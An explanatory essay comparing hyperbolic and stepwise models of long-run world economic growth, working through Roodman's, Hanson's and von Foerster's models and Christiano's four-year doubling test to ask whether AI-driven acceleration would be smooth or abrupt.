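# Whether a single hyperbolic growth curve implies a smooth or an abrupt AI-driven acceleration

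## Two readings of long-run growth, and what "abrupt" can mean

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Over the past twelve thousand years it has grown enormously, and its growth has sped up. This history has two common readings. On the single-curve reading, one process has been accelerating throughout, because a larger economy tends to grow faster. On the step reading, the world has passed through a few long eras of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the last, with comparatively short transitions between them. Forecasters use both readings to predict the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The first seems to imply that growth will climb continuously towards extreme rates, and the second that it will move quite suddenly into a much faster regime.

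*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people at $400 each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above that level, so output grew mostly because population did. By 2019 output had reached about $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000.

### Constant and shrinking doubling times

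A quantity's growth rate is its proportional increase per year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. When growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. A quantity growing at 3% a year therefore doubles every 23 years, and the doubling between 2000 and 2019 corresponds to growth of about 3.6% a year.

Growth is exponential when the rate stays the same however large the quantity becomes. It is hyperbolic when the rate rises as a power of the level:

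growth rate = s × level^B

Here s is a constant, and the feedback exponent B sets how strongly the level feeds back into its own growth rate. Growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is above zero. Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so when B is 1, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. Both curves in the table start with a 100-year doubling.

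| Doubling | Exponential: years it takes | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic (B = 1): years it takes | Hyperbolic (B = 1): years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 3rd | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 4th | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 5th | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 10th | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 199.8 |

The hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times within 200 years, so it goes to infinity at year 200. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone takes it as a forecast of infinite output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the singularity as marking where a model must break down, and adds that a hyperbola can still describe a long stretch of growth well before that point. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. For example,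 if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level, doubling times keep shrinking forever but the level stays finite at every date.

The best-known singularity date comes from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population stopped following that curve decades ago. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, had fallen by half by 2020.

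### One curve or a series of steps

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains why a larger population would grow faster. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can support, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its level, which is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1.

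Technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. Population then grows at g × p / (1 − α), where 1 − α is the share of land in production. The argument does not require B, the exponent relating the growth rate to the level, to be exactly 1. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a curve of this family to GWP since 10,000 BCE and estimated B at about 0.55, which means each doubling takes roughly two thirds as long as the last.

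Kremer tested the mechanism without relying on the world time series. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World held about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the population of Flinders Island had died out. If technological change had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the five regions lining up in order of land area would be 1 in 120. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size, but this is still decent evidence that population drives ideas. It is much weaker evidence about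 whether the curve is smooth, since larger populations could produce more ideas and still produce them in clusters. Kremer thought it plausible that the Industrial Revolution involved such a group of related inventions.

On the step reading, the clusters matter most. Foraging, farming and industry each had a typical growth rate, and the task is to explain the two transitions between them. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modeled this pattern as a sum of several exponentials.

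By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, a doubling time of at least 95,000 years. It grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 (doubling in about 1,900 years), by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600 (about 950 years), and by 2% in the 1960s (34 years). The large jumps between foraging, farming and industry fit either a single accelerating curve or a series of steady growth rates. The two readings differ on the farming era, when the rate seems to double. A single accelerating curve requires something like that increase, but if farming had one steady rate, the increase must be noise or error.

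The early data are too poor to settle the question. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, as far as he could tell, to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He judged a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution to be at least as consistent with the evidence as a hyperbola. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% larger than the estimate, the two farming-era growth rates become about 0.042% and 0.048%, and the acceleration almost disappears.

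### Why people reasoning about AI care

On the single-curve reading, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. This loop weakened once richer societies began to have fewer children. Tom Davidson, in a report on explosive growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument that AI could restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of the extra people. On this argument, we should expect the new loop to produce superexponential growth by default, because the old one did so before about 1880. The argument is only as strong as its assumption that AI systems would do for the production of ideas what additional people once did.

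On the step reading, the economy has twice shifted into a much faster growth regime, first with farming and then with industry, and AI is a candidate for the next shift. The precedent is the size and speed of those shifts, and this reading doesn't require growth to have risen gradually between them.

The same mathematics appears in work on AI systems, where the growing quantity is AI capability or efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that growth could be hyperbolic if AI speeds up AI research and that research yields better AI. They add that in finite systems, frictions typically bend such a curve into an S-shape far short of the singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) says hyperbolic growth has returned "as a hypothesis about software". AI capability could rise steeply without GWP doing the same, because firms have to put the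 AI to work first.

### Four meanings of "abrupt"

Disagreements about whether an AI transition would be abrupt often run together four different things.

In the narrowest sense, an abrupt change is a break in the curve, where output or its growth rate jumps from one value to another without passing through the values in between. A hyperbola has no such break before its singularity, and a sequence of growth eras need not have one either. A reply to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* illustrates this with the origins of farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they produce, and only the second part is growing, then growth in the total speeds up gradually as produced food becomes a larger share of it. This looks like a step when plotted over a long enough period, but a closer view shows a smooth change.

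The growth rate can also rise a great deal within a few years without any break. The hyperbola in the table takes a century to go from a growth rate of 0.5% a year to 1%, but only nine years, from year 190 to year 199, to go from 10% to 100%. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. He is discussing Davidson's forecast that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

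"Abrupt" can also mean a departure from the earlier trend, but that depends on which trend a forecaster extends. World growth of 10% a year would be a sharp departure from the steady growth of the last century and a half. A forecaster who extends a hyperbola fitted to the last twelve thousand years would instead think that such growth should already have happened, and would see the steady growth of recent decades as the anomaly. On Roodman's graph of GWP, which uses logarithmic scales for both output and time, even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line.

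For anyone who has to prepare, the amount of usable warning probably matters most. If the signs are clear for years beforehand, governments have time to act and researchers can test weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Otherwise, all the necessary safety work has to be ready in advance, with no trial and error.

A curve can be continuous and still give almost no warning. Alexander gives an example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a long-running dispute between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. He imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about gains on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The curve is exponential, so its growth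 rate never changes. The change is surprising because there is a threshold near human level and progress below it is poorly measured. An observer with the right measure and some idea of where the threshold lay could have seen the change coming for most of the seven years it takes to get from 0.1 to 200.

### The four-year test

In the essay "Takeoff speeds" (24 February 2018), Christiano proposed a criterion for the speed of takeoff that can be checked against later events. "Takeoff" here means the passage to very fast, AI-driven change. The takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, there has been no takeoff of either kind. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before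 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes the criterion and its extension to other scales, under which an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year one.

A four-year doubling means growth of about 17% a year, and a one-year doubling means about 69%, both compounded continuously. A hyperbola with B equal to 1 counts as slow because its four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling.

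The criterion concerns how fast growth rises in calendar time, so a curve with no break can count as slow or fast. A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% of human output to 100%. That nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth made up the difference, so the takeoff is just barely slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, it still grows as a smooth exponential, but the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. The total has grown by well under a factor of two over the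 previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Because the criterion measures only total output, a takeoff can also count as fast when the technology advances gradually. The post itself describes an economy in which AI advances steadily but remains a small part of output until it is close to transforming everything.

AI Impacts searched estimates of historical GWP for doublings that did not follow an earlier doubling at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, neither of which was the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginnings of agriculture. Both cases fall in the period for which the estimates are weakest.

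## What a single hyperbolic curve predicts

If output y has a growth rate of s × y^B, then the amount it gains each year is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

A change of variable solves this equation. Let x = y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output rises. Differentiating x gives dx/dt = −B × s, which is a constant, so x falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date. Output is infinite on that date. If T is the number of years left until then, x equals s × B × T, and converting x back into output gives

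y = (s × B × T)^(−1/B)

Putting this into s × y^B makes s cancel, which leaves a simple rule:

growth rate = 1 / (B × T)

B and the current growth rate therefore determine how long the curve takes to reach its singularity, whatever the size of the economy. An economy growing at 2% a year is 50 years from its singularity if B is 1, and 100 years away if B is 0.5.

The same line gives the rule for doublings. When output doubles, x and the time left both shrink to 2^(−B) of their earlier values. Each doubling therefore takes up the same share of the remaining time, 1 − 2^(−B), and lasts 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. When B is 0.55, each doubling takes up 32% of the time left and lasts 68% as long as the previous one.

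These formulas contain no date at which slow growth turns into fast growth. A graph of the last 1,000 years before the singularity has the same shape as a graph of the last 10, apart from the labels on the axes. The date of the apparent sharp bend therefore depends on how much time the graph covers.

### A singularity date that has passed

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that humans are different. People can communicate, so they can act together against nature, and a larger population might do this better and grow faster. To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola:

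population = 179 billion / T^0.99

This corresponds to a B of about 1.01, and the typical error was about 7%. The singularity came out at 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. With a margin that wide, the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster and his coauthors never expected the singularity to arrive and were more interested in how a society might regulate its population. Von Foerster's paper does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

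The predicted date of the singularity, November 13, 2026, has passed. Under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). One month before the singularity, the formula gives about 2 trillion people. The actual population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

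The failure took a long time to show in the population total. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday. On the population series that Roodman uses, however, the growth rate dropped below the one the formula requires in the mid-1970s. The total stayed above the curve until about 1993 because population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the break almost twenty years late.

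### Roodman's model

Fitting a smooth curve to the level of population treats every plague or boom as a temporary miss, after which history returns to the same path. Roodman wanted shocks to have lasting effects, so that a plague could delay everything that came after it. In his model, the change in world output Y over a very short time dt is

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

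The term with s is the hyperbolic feedback. The term with δ is a constant drift, which is negative if people, capital and knowledge tend to decay. In the last term, dW is a tiny random push up or down, and σ sets the size of the pushes. Roodman chose the exact form of the random term for convenience, because the substitution x = Y^(−B) then turns the equation into one that finance researchers had already solved. The model therefore gives exact probabilities for output at any later date. Output still becomes infinite when x reaches zero, but x now follows a random path.

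The data cover about three dozen dates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Each output figure is estimated population multiplied by estimated income per person. For the period before 1500, Roodman had income estimates only for the years 1 and 1000, plus the assumption of bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE. He filled the gaps by assuming income rose in step with population. The oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

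His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, he estimates a median explosion year of 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. He also fitted the model to data going back a million years, and to data that included every year since 1950 instead of one observation per decade.

| Data used | B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Median explosion year |
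|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 68% | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 74% | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 65% | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 70% | 2060 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because older figures are even more conjectural and because language probably changed how ideas spread. He prefers one observation per decade because temporary booms and slumps in yearly data can make the feedback look weaker than it is.

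Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, he also tried lowering them all, the oldest by almost two thirds and later ones by less. This moved B to 0.49 and the median explosion date to 2050. Raising them by corresponding factors gave 0.62 and 2043. These results are reassuring, but both tests push all the early figures in the same direction. They don't show what would happen if one ancient estimate were too high and the next too low, an error that could create a false acceleration within the farming era or hide a real one.

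The choice of series matters more. When Roodman applied the same method to population, B was 0.56 but the median explosion date moved to 2175, presumably because of the worldwide fall in birth rates. When he used an older output series by the economist Brad De Long, which ends in 2000, the median date was 2022.

### What randomness adds

Chance greatly affects the timing of the singularity when it is far away. Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories, all starting from the output of 10,000 BCE. Output exploded before 3000 BCE in one of them, and had still not exploded by 5000 CE in some others. The model's median explosion year from that starting point is 1527, so the real world is somewhat later than the median.

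When the model starts from 2019, the range is much narrower, with a 95% interval of 16 years either side of 2047, because shocks have little time to accumulate. Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make an explosion possible but not inevitable, yet the probability of no explosion was roughly 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the form of the model is correct. The prediction is far more likely to fail because the economy stops following any such equation, and the figure doesn't include that possibility.

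The random version can also be used to test whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around a single curve. Roodman fitted the model to data through 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for later dates, each time using only earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. But in recent decades, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If the model were right, the percentiles should be spread evenly, and each should be unrelated to the one before.

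Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is a real problem for the single-curve reading, and it comes from the most careful attempt to fit such a curve. But because the three high values are adjacent, they are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones, and a model with larger or more persistent shocks might fit them.

### How Roodman reads the infinity

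Roodman shows that the explosion arises not only in fitted curves but also in standard growth models, once technology, like capital, comes from investing part of the economy's output. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation, raising each from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the previous generation.

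Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Growth is then steady only because of that assumption. Roodman finds that if every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Under broadly plausible assumptions the economy explodes, and this can happen even if new ideas are getting harder to find.

Like Ord, he reads the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down. He thinks this happens because something the model ignores has become important. One such factor may be time, since the equation assumes that innovations spread instantly, when real ones take a while. Delays would rule out infinite output but could still allow an enormous increase. The model also fixes the shares that people invest and consume, though people may change these as conditions change.

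Roodman also modeled the supply of energy and natural resources by adding a resource that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. In the simulation, output took off about a thousand years earlier than it did without the resource, because the growing resource helped production. The boom then exhausted the resource, and output fell to almost nothing. The same feedback can therefore end in a boom or a collapse, depending on what else is in the model. Roodman concludes that the long-run path of the world economy is unstable. He thinks that if the old pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

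### From 3% growth to 30%

Given an estimate of B, we can use the rule that growth equals 1/(B × T) to calculate when growth would reach a given rate. The table below does this for a smooth curve with B equal to 0.55, from growth of 3% a year to 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth.

| Growth rate per year | Years since the start | Years left | Output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 60.6 | 1 |
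| 5% | 24.2 | 36.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 42.4 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 51.5 | 9.1 | 31 |
| 30% | 54.5 | 6.1 | 66 |

The growth rate takes 42 years to rise from 3% to 10%, and only 12 more to reach 30%. Output rises about 66-fold over those 54 years, because a tenfold increase in the growth rate requires output to rise by a factor of 10^(1/B).

The result is quite sensitive to B. If B is 1, growth takes 30 years to rise from 3% to 30%, and output rises tenfold in that time. If B is 0.43, the lowest of Roodman's estimates for world output, the same rise in growth takes 70 years, and output rises more than 200-fold.

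This calculation shows what would follow if growth began to obey the hyperbolic rule today, starting from 3%. It is not evidence that growth will do so. The singularity is 61 years away here but only 28 years after 2019 in Roodman's median because this calculation starts from the current growth rate, while his model works from the level of output. At the 2019 level of output, a smooth curve reaching its singularity in 2047 would already have growth of about 6.5% a year, well above the actual rate.

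### The curve under the four-year test

A takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if a four-year doubling of output ends before the first one-year doubling begins. B alone determines whether a hyperbola meets this condition.

A doubling uses up a share 1 − 2^(−B) of the time left. A doubling that lasts d years must therefore begin when d / (1 − 2^(−B)) years are left, and it ends when d / (2^B − 1) years are left. This gives two dates to compare:

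- The four-year doubling ends with 4 / (2^B − 1) years left.
- The first one-year doubling begins with 2^B / (2^B − 1) years left.

The four-year doubling finishes by the time the one-year doubling starts if 2^B is at most 4, which means B is at most 2. When B is exactly 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, so the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends. When B is above 2, doublings shorten faster, so the one-year doubling starts before the four-year doubling ends and the takeoff counts as fast.

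The proof applies equally to doublings of eight years and two years, or of 4,000 years and 1,000. A smooth hyperbola with B of 2 or less therefore could not have produced the two apparent exceptions that AI Impacts found in the data before 3000 BCE. They must reflect a shock, a bad estimate or a real step in growth.

All of Roodman's estimates for output and population are far below 2. So if world output keeps to a smooth curve of the kind that he and others have fitted to history, the takeoff will be slow by Christiano's definition. With B equal to 0.55, the final years look like this:

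| Event | Years left | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling begins | 12.6 | 14% |
| Four-year doubling ends | 8.6 | 21% |
| Growth passes 30% | 6.1 | 30% |
| First one-year doubling begins | 3.2 | 58% |

The gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is about 5.5 years. Across Roodman's four estimates for world output, it ranges from 4.5 to 7.7 years.

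### How much time that leaves

A gap of 5.5 years may not be enough time to do much. Output grows about sixfold during it, more than the world economy grew between 1970 and 2019. The gap is also shorter for higher values of B. It is two years when B is 1 and only four months when B is 1.7, the value Roodman found when he fitted his model to income per person. He considers the model a poor match for that series, but the calculation shows that a curve can still count as slow when the gap is only four months.

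Most of the absolute change also comes very late. Growth takes more than 54 years to rise from 3% to 30%, and half of the added output arrives in the last two years and nine months. Roodman's line for world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, then rises by another factor of about 60 over the next nine years.

How much this matters depends on whether people can respond faster as the economy speeds up. Every doubling is the same size on a logarithmic scale, and if governments and researchers can also use the new technology to work faster, they may get about as much done during each one as they did before. But some work, such as negotiating a treaty or watching for the long-term effects of a new system, takes a certain number of years however fast the economy grows. A one-year doubling leaves a quarter as much time for this work as a four-year doubling.

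Some signs would appear before a four-year doubling, though the earliest would be hard to interpret. On Roodman's figures, world output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and then slowed, so a return to 5% wouldn't show that the hyperbola had resumed. Growth of 10% would be much stronger evidence, since no year from 1950 to 2019 reached 8%. It would come 15 years before the first one-year doubling began if B is 0.55, and eight years before if B is 1.

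These intervals apply only if total output follows a single hyperbola. If AI stays a small part of the economy until late, as in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, total output would keep growing at close to its old rate until then, and the periods of 10% and 20% growth could be very short.

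## What a sequence of growth modes predicts

On the step reading, a small sector grows quickly inside a slow-growing economy until it is large enough to determine the overall growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled this process and fitted the model to two million years of world output. The numbers below come from the revision dated 3 May 2000. His data are mostly Brad De Long's estimates, with newer figures for the population before 10,000 BCE.

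### A sum of exponentials

Suppose an economy contains two activities, x and y, each growing at a constant rate, with y growing faster. Total output is x + y, and its growth rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by each activity's share of the total. While y is tiny, the total grows at about the rate of x. Once y makes up most of output, the total grows at about the rate of y. The total's growth rate rises only because y's share rises, since neither activity speeds up.

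Hanson first fitted a plain sum of this kind, which needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He identifies the first two with hunting and farming and the last with industry. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and Hanson thinks the fit needs it only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows.

The sum can't describe all of history. A sector that doubles every 15 years was ten billion times smaller 500 years earlier, so it must have had a beginning. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode and so find one sooner. That brings back the link between scale and growth that the single-curve reading depends on, except that scale now affects when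 the next mode begins.

### How sharp each step is

To let some steps be slower than others, Hanson replaced the sum with

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The substitution power is a. When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is whichever of x and y is larger, so the economy switches modes almost instantly. When a is close to zero, the switch is extremely slow. Economists call x and y substitutes when one can easily replace the other, and complements when each makes the other more useful.

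The growth rate of C is again a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the weight on the new mode is now

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The ratio w / (1 − w) equals (y/x)^a, which grows exponentially at a times the gap between the two growth rates. For w to rise from 10% to 90%, this ratio has to go from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.4, so

years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 / (a × gap in growth rates)

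If the new mode is much faster than the old one, this is about 6.3 times the new mode's doubling time, divided by a. The last column of the table gives the formula's values for Hanson's fit.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings of output | Substitution power a | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | not estimated | not estimated |
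| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 | 430 |

The step to farming was sharp. It took about 1% of the time that hunting economies needed to double, and ended within three doublings of the farming economy. The step to industry took fewer years but was far more gradual relative to the growth rates involved. It lasted about half of a farming-era doubling time, which is long enough for 68 doublings at the full industrial rate.

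Hanson's explanation is that hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

So even in the leading model of growth as a series of steps, a step need not be sudden, because one of the two past steps the model is based on was gradual. The two apparent exceptions that AI Impacts found, both around the start of farming, are consistent with this, but they are not independent confirmation because AI Impacts also relied mostly on De Long's data.

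The industrial estimate puts the halfway point of the step in 2020, so growth should still be climbing towards 11% a year. The formula gives about 5% for 2000 and 5.5% for 2019, but world output grew by about 3.6% a year between those dates. The two measures are not quite comparable, because De Long's preferred series adds an allowance for new kinds of goods, worth about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800. Even so, the economy seems to be growing more slowly than either Hanson's model or the hyperbola predicts.

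When a is as low as 0.094, x and y are also hard to interpret. Two equal modes would together produce about 1,600 times as much as either one alone, so x and y can't be the outputs of two actual sectors. It is safer to treat this value of a as describing how slowly the growth rate rose than as measuring how well farms and factories worked together.

### The dispute over fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the version with substitution powers. His best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and becomes infinite in 2004.

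Hanson's step models have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, which weakens this apparently decisive evidence for steps. A hyperbola has three: the constant s, the exponent B and the date of the singularity. Each of Hanson's models has eight. In comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argues that we should expect a model with twice as many parameters to fit much better, whether or not it is true. Each extra parameter also makes any particular version of the model less likely in advance, because the parameter could have taken many other values.

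Christiano also thinks the sequence of growth modes should be compared with Roodman's model, which includes random shocks, rather than with a smooth hyperbola. When he fitted curves to data simulated from noisy models of continuous growth, splicing two unrelated exponentials together often gave a good-looking fit, even though the simulated process had no steps. I-shaped or staircase-shaped graphs are therefore weak evidence of real steps.

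Predicting data that a model has not seen is a better test, because extra parameters don't automatically help. Hanson refitted his models using only data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted a factor of 35, and the actual figure was 37. The version with substitution powers, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to its later estimate of 6.3. The four-exponential prediction is impressive, but it covers only one century, and that model has the unexplained 58-year mode.

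### A mode that doubles every two weeks

Hanson assumes that the next transition between growth modes will resemble earlier ones. In his preferred fit, the doubling time halved 7.3 times between the growth of animal brains and hunting, 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. If the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years were halved as many times, the next doubling time would be 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, respectively.

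Hanson calls this a remarkably precise estimate, but much of the precision comes from the choice of model. The sum of four exponentials gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, so its longest projection is about 80 times its shortest. One of the three estimates in the preferred fit depends on animal brain size over 550 million years, which is not a measure of economic output. Without it, the projection rests on two steps. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

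The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the preferred fit would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with brain growth give 2072 or 2120.

Hanson also gives an example in which the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and arrives as gradually as industry did. In 2041 the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. The year before, the effect is below 0.4%. By 2047 the economy is growing by a larger factor than it had in the two million years to 2040.

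A low substitution power, a, does little to prevent an abrupt acceleration, because the length of a step also depends on the new mode's doubling time. With industry's value of a, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its influence on growth. With farming's value, it takes six weeks. Even in the slower case, if the old economy grows at 3%, total growth rises from 3.3% to 30% in about three years. The same rise takes 49 years on a hyperbola with B equal to 0.55.

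A rougher rule gives a similar answer. According to the blog post *Flexible Law Wins*, each past transition took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time, so the next should take about five years. The quarter figure is hard to reconcile with Hanson's own fit for industry, where the middle of the step takes nearly half of a farming-era doubling time. But using a half instead would only raise the estimate to about ten years.

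### A small new sector in an economy growing at 3%

The plain sum is easier to interpret than the version with a low substitution power, because x and y can represent actual sectors. Suppose the old economy grows at 3% a year and a new sector, perhaps one that AI runs almost entirely, can fully replace it. The table shows growth in total output as the new sector expands, for two doubling times. All rates are continuous, as elsewhere.

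| New sector's share of output | Growth per year, one-year doubling | Time since 1% share | Growth per year, two-week doubling | Time since 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 0 | 21% | 0 |
| 5% | 6.3% | 2.5 years | 93% | 33 days |
| 10% | 9.6% | 3.6 years | 184% | 48 days |
| 25% | 20% | 5.3 years | 454% | 71 days |
| 50% | 36% | 6.9 years | 906% | 93 days |

If the sector doubles every year, it takes almost seven years to grow from a barely visible share of world output to half of it, compared with three months if it doubles every two weeks. In the two-week case, total output is still growing at less than 5% a year about seven weeks before the sector reaches a 1% share, so annual statistics would give no useful warning.

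The two-week case is more extreme than the table suggests, because the first year in which total output doubles begins when the new sector is only about one hundred-millionth the size of the old economy. At 2019 world output, that is roughly $1 million a year, the output of a small business. Someone watching the sector could measure its growth, but to predict the doubling they would have to know that this business, unlike other fast-growing ones, would not slow down.

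Hanson points out that many economic processes grow much faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all of them slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them. A new growth mode is a rare exception that changes the rest of the economy enough to keep growing. The table is based on the assumption that AI would be such an exception, which the history of past steps can't establish.

### When the step fails the four-year test

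*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* specifies that Christiano's test counts a four-year doubling only if it ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Without this condition, any growth path with a one-year doubling would pass the test, because any four years that include a one-year doubling also at least double output.

For a plain sum, we can find the exact speed at which a step starts to fail. Let the old economy's output be 1 when the first one-year doubling begins, let the new sector's output be n, and let m be the factor by which the new sector grows each year. A year later, the old economy has grown to 1.03 and the new sector to n × m. The total has doubled, so

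1.03 + n × m = 2 × (1 + n)

which gives n = 0.97 / (m − 2). The faster the new sector grows, the smaller it is when the one-year doubling begins.

Four years earlier, the old economy produced 0.887 and the new sector produced n / m^4. The takeoff is slow if their sum is at most half of 1 + n. The sum equals half of 1 + n when m is about 3.23, which means the new sector doubles every 7.1 months. At that growth rate, n is 0.79, so total output is 1.79, double the 0.894 of four years before.

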